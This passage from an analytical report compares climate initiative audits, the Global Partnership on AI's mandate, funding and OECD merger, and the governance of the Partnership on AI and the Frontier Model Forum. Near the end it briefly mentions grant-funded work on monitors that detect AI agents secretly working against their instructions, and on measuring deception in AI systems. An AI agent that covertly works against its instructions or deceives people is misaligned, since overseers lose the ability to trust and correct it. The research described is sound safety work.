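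Sander Chan was an author of both Johannesburg studies, the study of the 2014 summit, the study of 276 initiatives, the 2022 report and the note that defines the score. His involvement in all of them makes the results easier to compare but means they are not independent confirmations of one another.

An audit from the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a think tank in New Delhi, is a useful check because a different team did it using a different method. *Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025) covers 203 initiatives from the UN climate conferences between 2015 and 2024 in which national governments had a main role. It sorts them by what the public record showed about their progress, rather than matching outputs to functions.

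| Status | What the record showed | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal accomplished | The initiative had achieved its stated goals | 5% | 10 |
| Continuous engagement | Regular updates on progress | 39% | 79 |
| Ad hoc engagement | Some activity, with sporadic updates | 32% | 65 |
| Announcement only, or stalled | Nothing after the launch, or no verifiable updates | Over a fifth | 49 |

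The 2023 conference produced 46 initiatives and the 2024 conference about 30, so many had existed for less than two years. Climate goals also tend to have distant deadlines. For both reasons, the 5% is not a success rate. More worryingly, 53% of the initiatives had no clearly defined target, so nobody will ever be able to say whether they succeeded. Only 28%, or about 57 of the 203, had a budget.

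Failure rates differ across the audits, at about 35% of the 2014 actions, 60% of the 601 initiatives and 24% of the 203. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Manimaran and colleagues gave credit for activity and updates, while Kuramochi and colleagues required an output that matched a function. For anyone founding a platform, the 60% figure is the most useful warning, because it comes from the largest sample and those initiatives failed an easy test.

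### Do staff, money and monitoring cause delivery?

The better-equipped initiatives seem to deliver more. Manimaran and colleagues found that over 70% of initiatives with continuous engagement had organisational and monitoring arrangements, while only 14% of the stalled ones had monitoring. Of the ten or so that had accomplished their goals, 80% had started with clear targets. The study of the 2014 summit also cites earlier research that linked performance to money and organisational capacity, and the CoAct Database website reports that smaller and poorer initiatives often lag behind.

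A secretariat, a budget and a monitoring plan may not be the reason a platform delivers, because initiatives do not get these things at random. Backers who care about the work are more likely both to pay for staff and to do the work themselves, so the staff could appear to make a large difference even if they added nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 100 initiatives, 50 have committed backers and 50 have half-hearted ones. Of those with committed backers, 80% deliver, compared with 20% of the rest. Having a secretariat makes no difference to these rates, but 40 of the 50 initiatives with committed backers set one up, compared with only 10 of the other 50.

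| | Committed backers | Half-hearted backers | Initiatives that deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a secretariat | 40 | 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Without a secretariat | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

An auditor who could not see how committed the backers were would find that initiatives with a secretariat were more than twice as likely to deliver. Nobody knows whether the real figures are similar, but a gap this large could appear even if secretariats had no effect on delivery.

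Similarly, Hoppe and Scheewel cite research suggesting that countries are more likely to join an initiative when they are already close to its target. One example is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to move from coal to clean energy. If coal use then falls in the member countries, some of that fall would have happened anyway. Hoppe and Scheewel say their own comparison of countries does not allow causal inference.

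Some of the evidence is also circular. The audit by Manimaran and colleagues counted an initiative as continuously engaged if it published regular updates on its progress. A body with a monitoring arrangement is likely to publish such updates, because they are largely what monitoring produces, so a link between monitoring and "progress" followed partly from the definition. Similarly, Hoppe and Scheewel's eight indicators of institutional robustness include staff, governance and budget transparency, but also the function-output score itself, so a correlation between overall robustness and outputs would be partly a correlation of the score with itself.

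Another difficulty is that most of the data come from the initiatives themselves. Coders for the CoAct Database work from websites, reports, newsletters and social media accounts. They are trained, and the team regularly has two people code the same initiatives to see whether they agree. This reduces misreadings, but it can't reveal work that nobody posted online. A body with a communications officer will leave a fuller record than one run by volunteers, even if their work is equally good. Initiatives may also gain staff because they have already succeeded, since funders like to support projects that have results to show.

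At least one error probably has the opposite effect, making secretariats look less useful than they are. The energy actions inside the International Renewable Energy Agency could draw on the agency's organisation. If an audit records such an action as having no dedicated staff, it counts a productive initiative as one without a secretariat.

The best evidence that organisation matters comes from the requirements summit organisers set. Chan and colleagues studied 276 initiatives and found that a summit could improve effectiveness by emphasising minimum requirements for institutional robustness. This is more convincing than a comparison of initiatives that chose their own arrangements, because when all initiatives face the same rule, whether one has monitoring depends less on its backers' enthusiasm.

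Even so, such a rule may work either by leading initiatives to organise themselves better or by putting off the ones that were never serious. Kuramochi and colleagues recommend that summit organisers ask for evidence of progress, capacity or resources before they feature an initiative. That would be sensible in either case, because both effects make the list of initiatives more credible. But the difference is crucial for a funder deciding whether to pay for staff at an existing platform, because if the rule only screens out weak candidates, adding staff to a weak platform will not make it stronger.

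A proper test would follow the same bodies before and after they gained or lost staff for an outside reason, such as a budget cut at the host. A stronger test would have a funder choose at random which of several similar applicants gets a secretariat. None of these audits used either method.

It is still reasonable to believe that staff help. Somebody has to write the reports and organise the meetings, and the actions inside the energy agency started quickly because they did not have to find people to do this. In case studies discussed in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on partnerships for sustainability, Andonova, Faul and Piselli also found that organisations acting as brokers between the partners, often non-profits, contributed to good management and adaptability. But the audits don't show how large the benefit is. They are better grounds for worrying about a platform with no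 staff, money or host than for trusting one that has all three.

### What the outputs changed

Even a perfect audit of outputs would not show whether they made any difference. The study of the 2014 summit could not determine whether the better performers were existing projects under a new name. For any that were, the summit would have added almost nothing, however good the outputs were.

Hoppe and Scheewel used a more direct method to study five large climate initiatives. They picked two member countries for each and asked what policies the country had before it joined, whether joining led to new ones, and how far the initiative had influenced progress. They chose the cases without regard to performance, which avoids selecting only successes. Case studies like these can distinguish a new policy from one that was already planned, but they are slow, and researchers still have to judge what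 would have happened without the initiative. The five initiatives were also unusual, since each had to be active, have a quantifiable target, and offer good data. Most of the 203 initiatives in the New Delhi audit would have failed the requirement for a quantifiable target.

Individual partnerships have a better record than the large audits suggest, at least when their aims are narrow. Andonova and colleagues found that partnerships tend to reach goals that are specific and have lasting support from their main partners. Narrow goals are easier to meet and to check, but they can leave out things that matter. One programme aimed to place 10% of the Brazilian Amazon in protected areas, met that target and raised it to 15%. Civil society groups in Brazil objected that it concentrated on protected areas at the expense of the people living there.

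### How far this applies to research bodies

The function-output method suits research bodies reasonably well. Spreading knowledge was the most common function among the 2014 climate actions, so the method's early results come largely from bodies that produce reports and hold meetings rather than build wind farms. But research and educational organisations made up only 5% of the participants and 6% of the lead partners, so the failure rates mainly describe actions led by governments and international organisations.

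A research body should find it easier than most climate initiatives to produce something, because it needs no land or construction permits and a small team can write a paper without a large budget. During the pandemic, according to Kuramochi and colleagues, outputs such as research publications and websites began to fall later than training courses and infrastructure, and fell more slowly. The pass mark for a research body should therefore be higher. For the function of producing knowledge, it would be better to count only published research or a usable dataset, not conference attendance.

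An audit after twelve months favours bodies that hold events, because a seminar takes weeks to organise and a serious research project can take years. Andonova and colleagues found that durable partnerships sometimes needed a long start-up phase, in which they gave up quick results for later effectiveness. A score of zero in the first year is forgivable if the body has a work plan with dates, but much less so in the third. Scoring every year would show whether a body was slow to start or continued to produce nothing.

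The closest precedents in their book are ten partnerships in which universities, governments, companies and philanthropic organisations develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for neglected diseases. The partnerships attracted more research investment, led to new medical products, and got participants to share knowledge more openly in a field where companies normally compete. These results look a lot like what the founders of AI safety platforms hope for.

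There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, a medicine has to pass trials, so everyone can agree on whether the project has succeeded, but few questions in AI safety have such a clear end point. Second, the companies had neglected these diseases because there was little profit in them, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. But an AI company that shares its safety research may be giving away details of its main product.

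Another case in the book shows that a productive research institution may not last. INBio, a biodiversity institute in Costa Rica, created a useful national inventory of species. But INBio depended heavily on political and market conditions, and it eventually ceased to exist. Auditors in its good years would have missed this risk unless they had checked where its money came from.

Climate initiatives also had advantages that AI platforms lack, including the annual UN conference, its secretariat, and a public UN portal where they could register and report. Even so, Chan and colleagues told the UN's climate champions in 2025 that monitoring and follow-up remained weak and that underperforming initiatives had been neglected. AI platforms may have richer backers, which could help with the shortage of funds that was so common after Johannesburg. But without a comparable portal, anyone who wants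 to score an AI platform first has to collect its promises and outputs by hand.

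## Setting the mandate, the host and the budget

Before a platform can produce anything, its founders have to decide what it is for, which organisation will host it and who will pay. The climate audits link clear targets, staff and money to delivery, but they don't show how a poor choice harms a platform. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is more useful for that because its members made these choices in 2020, ran into trouble with all of them and had to choose again in 2024, and both rounds are documented.

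### From climate-style panel to partnership

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. They wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Under the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister, the panel would analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports when members asked.

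Canada and France could promote the idea when each chaired the G7. Canada held the presidency in 2018, the year of the Charlevoix summit, according to Global Affairs Canada. France hosted the next summit, in Biarritz in August 2019, according to *Previous G7 Summits* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the fullest history of GPAI, dates both presidencies a year too early.

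By May 2019 the design included a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual conference of experts. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU as interested. The United States was not on the list but joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition without China, according to Brookings. The name changed from "panel" to "partnership" because the Trump administration did not want the body associated with the climate panel.

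Fourteen countries and the EU launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020) set up four expert working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD would host the secretariat, while centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts' projects. Membership grew to 25 by 2022 and 29 by 2024. In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own work on AI.

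### A mandate with two readings

The founders changed the mandate as well as the name. Their 2020 statement no longer promised to guide policy development, and instead said GPAI would "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied projects. The OECD's announcement the same day described the gap as one between theory and practice "on AI policy" (OECD, 2020). The founders' wording could be read as an instruction to build tools, and the OECD's as an invitation to advise ministers.

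According to Brookings, experts and some governments read GPAI's mandate differently. The experts joined expecting to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy, in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful outputs.

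The experts' own reports support the first half of this better than the second. In GPAI's 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, they mainly asked governments for a closer relationship. The outgoing chair, Joanna Shields, wrote of the experts that GPAI needed to "trust them, listen to them". The experts also advised governments to consider regulating AI or issuing guidelines for industry, the kind of advice some governments had never wanted from them.

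But the report also describes more than a dozen projects, and most had something to show after two years. These are typical:

| Project | What the experts listed as achieved by late 2022 |
|---|---|
| AI in workplaces | 140 case studies from more than 15 countries |
| Fair work | A report with ten principles for using AI at work |
| Data justice | Guides, 12 reports by partner organisations, a video and a bibliography |
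| AI for small firms | An online portal, which four member countries had tried out |
| Social media | A proposed way for companies to report how their recommendations affect users |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Two uses selected for a later demonstration, and a partnership with Singapore |
| "Living lab" for AI at work | A first prototype, still in progress |

GPAI therefore produced a fair number of outputs, at least compared with the climate initiatives, many of which produced none. It is harder to tell whether those outputs were useful. The experts defined "impact" as what a project had delivered and how it matched GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals, so a project could have impact even if nobody used its work. The small-firms portal comes closest to uptake, since France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested it. For the fair-work project, the report lists a different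 project's objectives, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot compare what the project delivered with what it set out to do.

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) counts 18 projects delivered that year, but in the foreword the chair describes 18 "solutions" as in the pipeline. It is unclear whether these are separate lists. The chair also writes that some of the experts' work had found its way into executive orders and AI directives, but she doesn't name the work or the orders. A footnote naming them could have proved the claim, which, if true, is the most important result in the report.

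The same report describes a better way to work with governments. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the American members asked for a quick analysis of generative AI. The experts met with governments the following May and then proposed a project on the safety of such systems. Six months is slow for a quick analysis, but the experts had a definite question and knew which government wanted the answer.

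A founder can make the mandate specific by naming the intended user, the product and the limits. "Guide the responsible development of AI" names none of these. A safety platform's mandate could instead be to "publish one test method a year for a dangerous capability, in a form that national institutes can run, and make no recommendations on legislation." Some experts would decline to join on those terms, which is much better than having them discover the terms two years later. The UN scientific panel has a similarly definite job, since it must produce an annual report for its members.

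A narrow mandate may become outdated in a field that changes this quickly. A platform founded in 2020 to study only recommendation systems would have had little to contribute in 2023. Members can address this by scheduling regular reviews of the mandate, perhaps every two years, rather than leaving it vague from the start.

### Two countries in charge

The centres in Montreal and Paris helped with administration and also oversaw the working groups. They brought these groups together in the wider expert group, so two countries organised all the substantive work, according to Brookings. Other members felt little ownership, and institutions elsewhere had no clear way to contribute.

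The 2023 report suggests that control was hard to share because Canada and France provided the base funding for projects. The experts planned 25 projects for 2024. Thirteen continued earlier work, and the 12 new ones needed money from other members. One proposal was to audit how AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct. The experts were looking for a sponsor for it about six months before the Seoul summit, where companies made safety promises that no official body would check.

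Some other countries did contribute. Britain put significant money into a data catalogue for cutting carbon emissions, Singapore supported the work on privacy, and Japan later added a third centre, in Tokyo, so "no clear channel" seems a little strong. But the arrangement made it awkward to contribute. As Brookings points out, governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government, and the centres belonged to Canada and France. Paying an international organisation is much easier.

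Founders who want several countries to share control should set up an account that all those countries can pay into before deciding where the research will take place. A national centre can still run projects under contract, but it shouldn't also control the only budget for them.

### What US$5–7 million a year buys

GPAI's founders attracted members partly by letting countries expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. They were slow to see how much funding the secretariat would need. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. It recommends that a new international body receive at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or US$25–35 million in total.

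GPAI's secretariat probably had far less than the recommended minimum. The merger proposal from GPAI (2024) puts contributions to the secretariat at EUR 54,000, apparently per member and per year. If all 29 members had paid that amount, the secretariat would have received about EUR 1.6 million, roughly a third of the minimum. Canada and France also funded their centres, but the other members had no say over that money.

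The table below is a hypothetical budget for a platform with its own staff and projects. It assumes that an employee costs US$200,000 a year, including pension, office and travel, and that an average project costs US$150,000.

| | US$5 million a year | US$7 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people: $2.4 million | 15 people: $3.0 million |
| Meetings and experts' travel | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
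| Audit, IT and reserve | $0.3 million | $0.4 million |
| Projects | 12 projects: $1.8 million | 20 projects: $3.0 million |

With these assumptions, 40% more money pays for 67% more projects, because a platform needs a director, an accountant and a meeting room whatever its size. For the same reason, a budget cut would fall mostly on research. Even the larger budget would not pay for the 25 projects that GPAI's experts planned for 2024. Projects that test the most advanced models could cost much more than US$150,000 each because of the computing they need, so a safety platform might fund only a few.

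Guaranteeing the budget for five years matters as much as its size. If members decide each year whether to pay, a director can responsibly offer only one-year contracts, and good researchers will start looking for their next job after a few months. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed sum. At 3% a year, US$5 million in the fifth year buys what US$4.4 million buys in the first, and the difference would fund nearly four of the twelve projects. A five-year agreement should include annual increases or start with fewer commitments.

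US$5 million is less than the Swiss government expects to spend on the main event of the 2027 summit, but divided equally among GPAI's 15 founding members, it would have come to about US$333,000 each, or about US$172,000 each among 29 members. Both figures are several times the contribution in the merger proposal, so founders who recruit members by promising low costs will struggle to raise the money later. They could ask large technology companies to make up the difference, but companies usually attach conditions to such funding.

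### An existing host or a new organisation

GPAI had a host from the beginning, but only for its secretariat. An agreement between Canada, France and the OECD covered this hosting until December 2023. According to the merger proposal, members failed to negotiate a replacement that year and got a six-month extension. A working group of 18 members then considered whether to move the secretariat out of the OECD and keep the rest of GPAI as it was, or to merge with the OECD's AI work under GPAI's name. The members chose the merger in March 2024.

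GPAI's executive council approved the final text on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out. Ministers had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as consent. A platform that depends on a host needs a longer notice period, perhaps two years, and a written agreement on who keeps its name, data and staff if the arrangement ends.

The merger solved some practical problems at once. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, so members needed no new funding agreement. Countries outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year. GPAI's experts joined ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, which ended some duplication.

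According to Brookings, the OECD, with technical input from this network, did the practical work that governments had wanted from GPAI but had not received. The OECD produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, which others used as a basis for managing risk. It also worked on tracking AI incidents and collected tools for problems such as biased training data.

The dates make that doubtful. In its own timeline, the OECD dates the launch of ONE AI to 2020, the same year as GPAI's, and it had already assembled a group of AI experts in 2018. So the host was running a similar network from the start, before GPAI could have left any vacuum. The two may well have competed for the same experts and the same governments' attention. Before signing, founders should ask a possible host what it already does on their subject, and agree in writing on who will do what.

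Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings account, was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, with responsibility for hosted bodies including GPAI (Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*). He retired in July 2023 (OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*), so he held that post for most of the period he criticises. He knew the problems at first hand, but he also had reason to judge the OECD kindly and the two centres harshly.

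Wyckoff's account of the money and the experts' frustration fits GPAI's own documents. His verdict that the experts produced little of use has less support. But he doesn't favour consolidation everywhere. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues for a network of institutions in global AI governance rather than a single central one.

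GPAI's history is also weak evidence against founding a new organisation, because GPAI never had its own budget and legal identity. In 2024 its members rejected an option that would have moved the secretariat out of the OECD but kept the old governance structure. A properly funded independent body might have done better than either that option or the merger.

Such independence would be most valuable in publishing. Under the merger proposal, OECD staff draft an outline with the experts and present it to a steering group and then to the plenary, the meeting of all members. The staff then write the full document, which the plenary must approve by consensus before publication. Governments have a reason to use the result because they have all agreed to it, but any one of them can hold up a report that embarrasses it or one of its companies.

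Experts can get around this by publishing outside the official programme under a related brand, after members have had three weeks to comment. But the partnership's budget doesn't pay for such work, so the experts who most need independence have to find their own funding.

For a platform with a few million dollars a year, an existing host is still the sensible default. It can receive governments' money and employ people from the first day, while a new organisation would use up much of its early budget and goodwill setting up the same arrangements. The main reason to decline a host would be if it insists on approving research findings before publication. The founders should then look for another host, such as a university, before deciding to create a new organisation.

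### What the merged partnership has done

The new arrangement started on schedule. Its first plenary took place in Paris in November 2024 (DeMello, *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*), and ministers met in Belgrade in December. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the EU, and more than 500 experts. It had 150 experts in 2023, but much of the increase presumably comes from combining the two networks.

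Membership fees contribute little to GPAI's finances. Six countries outside the OECD were members at the time of the merger, and Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since. At EUR 20,000 each, the eight pay EUR 160,000 a year, roughly the cost of one employee in the hypothetical budget above. GPAI's stability therefore depends on the OECD's members continuing to prioritise AI when they agree on the organisation's overall budget.

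The work itself has moved towards what governments originally asked for. In the summary of a ministerial meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) lists several products and activities that were already running and that members wanted to expand or continue:

- a database of national AI policies
- a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI
- a framework through which organisations report on how they apply the Hiroshima code, a voluntary G7 code of conduct for advanced AI
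- analysis of emerging developments, including AI agents

The planned additions included live data on computing capacity and investment, a policy toolkit that countries outside GPAI would help to write, and a study of AI in agriculture. Ministers called the merger a success, but they had approved it themselves, so their judgment is weak evidence. The list is more informative because its items have identifiable users, such as officials who want to compare their country's policy with others, or developers looking for a way to test a system.

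It is less clear how much of this exists because of GPAI. The catalogue and the policy database both carry the name of the OECD's AI observatory, which dates from 2020, and the OECD might have maintained them without the merger. GPAI has at least given countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Senegal, an equal vote on the programme.

The applied research that the founders promised in 2020 now plays a smaller part. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo still run pilot projects and competitions, and they reported on these to the ministers in New Delhi. But under the merger agreement, Canada, France and Japan each still fund their own centre, so experimental work depends mainly on three national budgets.

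## Choosing members and protecting independence

Research on AI safety needs resources held mostly by companies, such as early access to new models, the engineers who trained them and records of how people misuse them. It also needs readers to trust the results, and they have less reason to when the companies pay for the work. A platform's founders therefore have to decide how widely to open membership and how much company money to take.

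A small group of developers can agree on a test method in a few meetings, and its members may tell each other about weaknesses they would never mention in front of a hundred organisations. A broad membership takes longer to agree and may settle for wording so mild that nobody objects. But it gives the research more legitimacy and brings in people who know things that engineers often don't, such as what happens to workers when software schedules their shifts.

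Funders can distort research without falsifying anything. The least visible way is to keep a topic off the agenda, because that leaves no study for anyone to criticise. A company can also press for softer conclusions during review, or refuse to let researchers publish what they found in a model it lent them. Foundations also have favourite subjects, and a government that backs a platform, as China's does the World Internet Conference, may not welcome findings about its own policies.

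Two American organisations made almost opposite choices.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2016 | 2023 |
| Members | About 140 listed partners and funders | Six AI companies |
| Board | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits | Representatives of the members |
| Money | 53% from companies, 47% from philanthropy (2025) | Members' fees |
| Main work | Guidance, reports and meetings | Technical reports, information sharing, research grants |

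### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft funded the Partnership on AI's start with multi-year grants, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. Tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that the Partnership took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million in its first two years. This reserve allowed it to keep operating while it ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, $7.3 million in all.

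The Partnership's revenue recovered to $9.0 million in 2024, and it spent $8.4 million. Both figures exceed the US$5–7 million a year that Brookings recommends for a new international body. The Partnership ended the year with net assets equal to about ten months of spending, so it could probably have survived the loss of a large funder for a while.

Companies provided slightly more than half of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In May 2026, the Partnership announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of American foundations (Partnership on AI, 2026). The grant is welcome, but it equals less than 6% of the Partnership's 2024 revenue and won't change companies' share much.

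Several rules limit what companies get for their money. Their main contributions go to the general budget, so they can't fund one project and withhold money from another. Non-profit organisations hold half the seats on the board. The board approves the overall research plan but has no say over a project's findings.

These rules protect the findings better than they protect the agenda. Company representatives hold half the board's seats when it approves the research plan, which is probably enough to stop a plan they all dislike. The chair has usually come from a company too. The tax filings list Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair from 2017 to 2023, and the 2025 chair was Jerremy Holland, who directs AI research at Apple. In 2025 the Partnership set up a council of outside researchers to advise it on independence and rigour, but it is too early to judge the council's effect.

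In 2020 the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, confirmed that it had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies. A week earlier, a US congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four had funded the Partnership from the start. The omission doesn't prove that they kept the topic off the agenda, since a young organisation can't study everything and the Partnership had begun a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. But outsiders could not find out whether anyone had proposed the topic and been turned down.

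The Partnership's best-documented product is its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of voluntary practices for organisations that make or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video. Eighteen of the framework's supporters wrote case studies about it. The last of these came from Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa. In 2025 the Partnership also published three reports on AI agents, guidelines on collecting demographic data, and guidance on involving people affected by AI systems. NIST, the American standards agency, cited a Partnership report on how developers document their models.

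All of this evidence of use comes from the Partnership itself. The citation shows that someone at NIST found the report relevant, a modest form of uptake. The case studies are better evidence because named organisations describe their own practice, though a framework's supporters are the most likely to speak well of it. It remains unclear whether any company did something it would not have done anyway.

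### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 and resigned a year later. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it had looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It said it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one.

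Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years, that changing an industry takes time, and that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership. Her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where taking a position would do the most good.

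The complaint about facial recognition is the weaker one. The members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against it. An organisation that depends on agreement among such members was never likely to call for a ban. It had taken a clear position against using algorithms to assess the risk that defendants pose before trial, but its founders presumably had less to lose on that issue.

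Access Now's complaint about influence is harder to dismiss. Lyons may have been right that companies were changing, but nobody could check because she withheld their names. According to VentureBeat, the Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whether civil society groups had shaped the text or only attended the discussions.

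The Partnership has continued to grow, gaining 13 partners in 2025. The web version of Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* quotes welcoming words from new partners such as South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Most of the organisations the Partnership lists are still non-profits and universities, but Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, no longer appear. They may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's. But if a platform's most confrontational members leave, it can keep the same number of non-profits and hear much less criticism. Assessing a broad membership therefore means looking at who has left as well as how many have joined.

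### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has no civil society members. Its *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale. The company must also publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for managing them, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and promise at least three years of funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta have joined since.

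The capability requirement is looser than the short list of members suggests. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company can qualify while some months behind its competitors. The safety requirements are useful because they give companies that want to join a reason to publish their policies. But representatives of the existing members make up the Forum's board, and those members have an interest in how strictly it applies the requirements.

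The Frontier Model Forum's narrow membership suits its main subject, the risk that AI helps people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Its website lists separate lines of work on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and companies' safety frameworks. Its technical reports cover practical matters such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. The engineers who run such tests are well qualified to write this guidance, but less qualified to decide how much risk the public should accept.

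Information sharing shows both an advantage and a drawback of a small membership. In March 2025, less than two years after the Forum began, its members agreed to warn each other about threats. Such an agreement would have been far harder to reach among 140 organisations. But according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum was originally supposed to set up a channel between industry, civil society and government. The 2025 agreement covers only the member companies, so it is partial delivery by the standard of function-output fit.

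The AI Safety Fund is the Forum's main way of supporting outsiders. It began in late 2023 with over $10 million from the four founding companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, so philanthropic money can have company connections too. The whole fund is only slightly larger than the Partnership's 2024 spending.

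The AI Safety Fund gave its first grants, described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, to researchers it had approached itself. They were to develop ways of evaluating advanced models, but could study only versions that companies had already deployed. This restriction is understandable, as unreleased models are valuable secrets, but it means the research came too late to affect decisions to release the versions studied.

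The second round was more open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. The average grant was at least $450,000, enough for a small team to work for a year or more. The projects are serious and cover subjects that could embarrass the fund's corporate donors. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect when an AI agent secretly works against its instructions. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

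The fund has since become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly, so companies whose models the grantees may test also oversee the organisation that awards the grants. There is no sign that the companies have interfered. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money is reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems, and someone has to decide which problems are urgent. An outside panel could decide this at little extra cost.

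Three of the six members are now planning another organisation. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 and intend it to start without government oversight. It would set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and might test AI models itself. The plan is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

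FINRA, however, works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it. Six companies that all passed the Forum's entry test can't agree on who should judge them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing. It also describes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as opposed to industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

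### Evidence from other industries

Access Now's disappointment has many precedents outside AI. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that investigated whether multi-stakeholder initiatives protect human rights, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in July 2020. The report covers 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. It draws on about a decade of the group's research into how such initiatives work, including who governs them, how they monitor companies and what victims of abuse can do.

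It concluded that the initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or getting them a remedy. They did better as places for dialogue, learning and building trust. One reason they fell short was that they rarely gave real power to the people companies had harmed. Professional advocacy groups often sat on the boards instead, with far less money and staff than the companies.

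There are good objections to the study. It looked closely at the initiatives' rules and governance, which are only indirect evidence of what happens in a forest or a factory. It had no comparison group, so a weak initiative may still have been better than nothing in countries where the state did not enforce its own laws. Some of the initiatives had never promised to compensate victims. MSI Integrity also came to favour businesses controlled by workers and communities, which gave it a reason to judge the alternatives harshly. But these objections do not show that such initiatives can replace regulation. Supporters would need evidence that the initiatives work, and the study found few serious attempts to collect any.

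The conclusion is partly reassuring for a research platform, because researchers need dialogue and trust to get access to models, not the power to punish anyone. For example, a platform that studies how to measure deception in AI systems can succeed even if it never disciplines a company.

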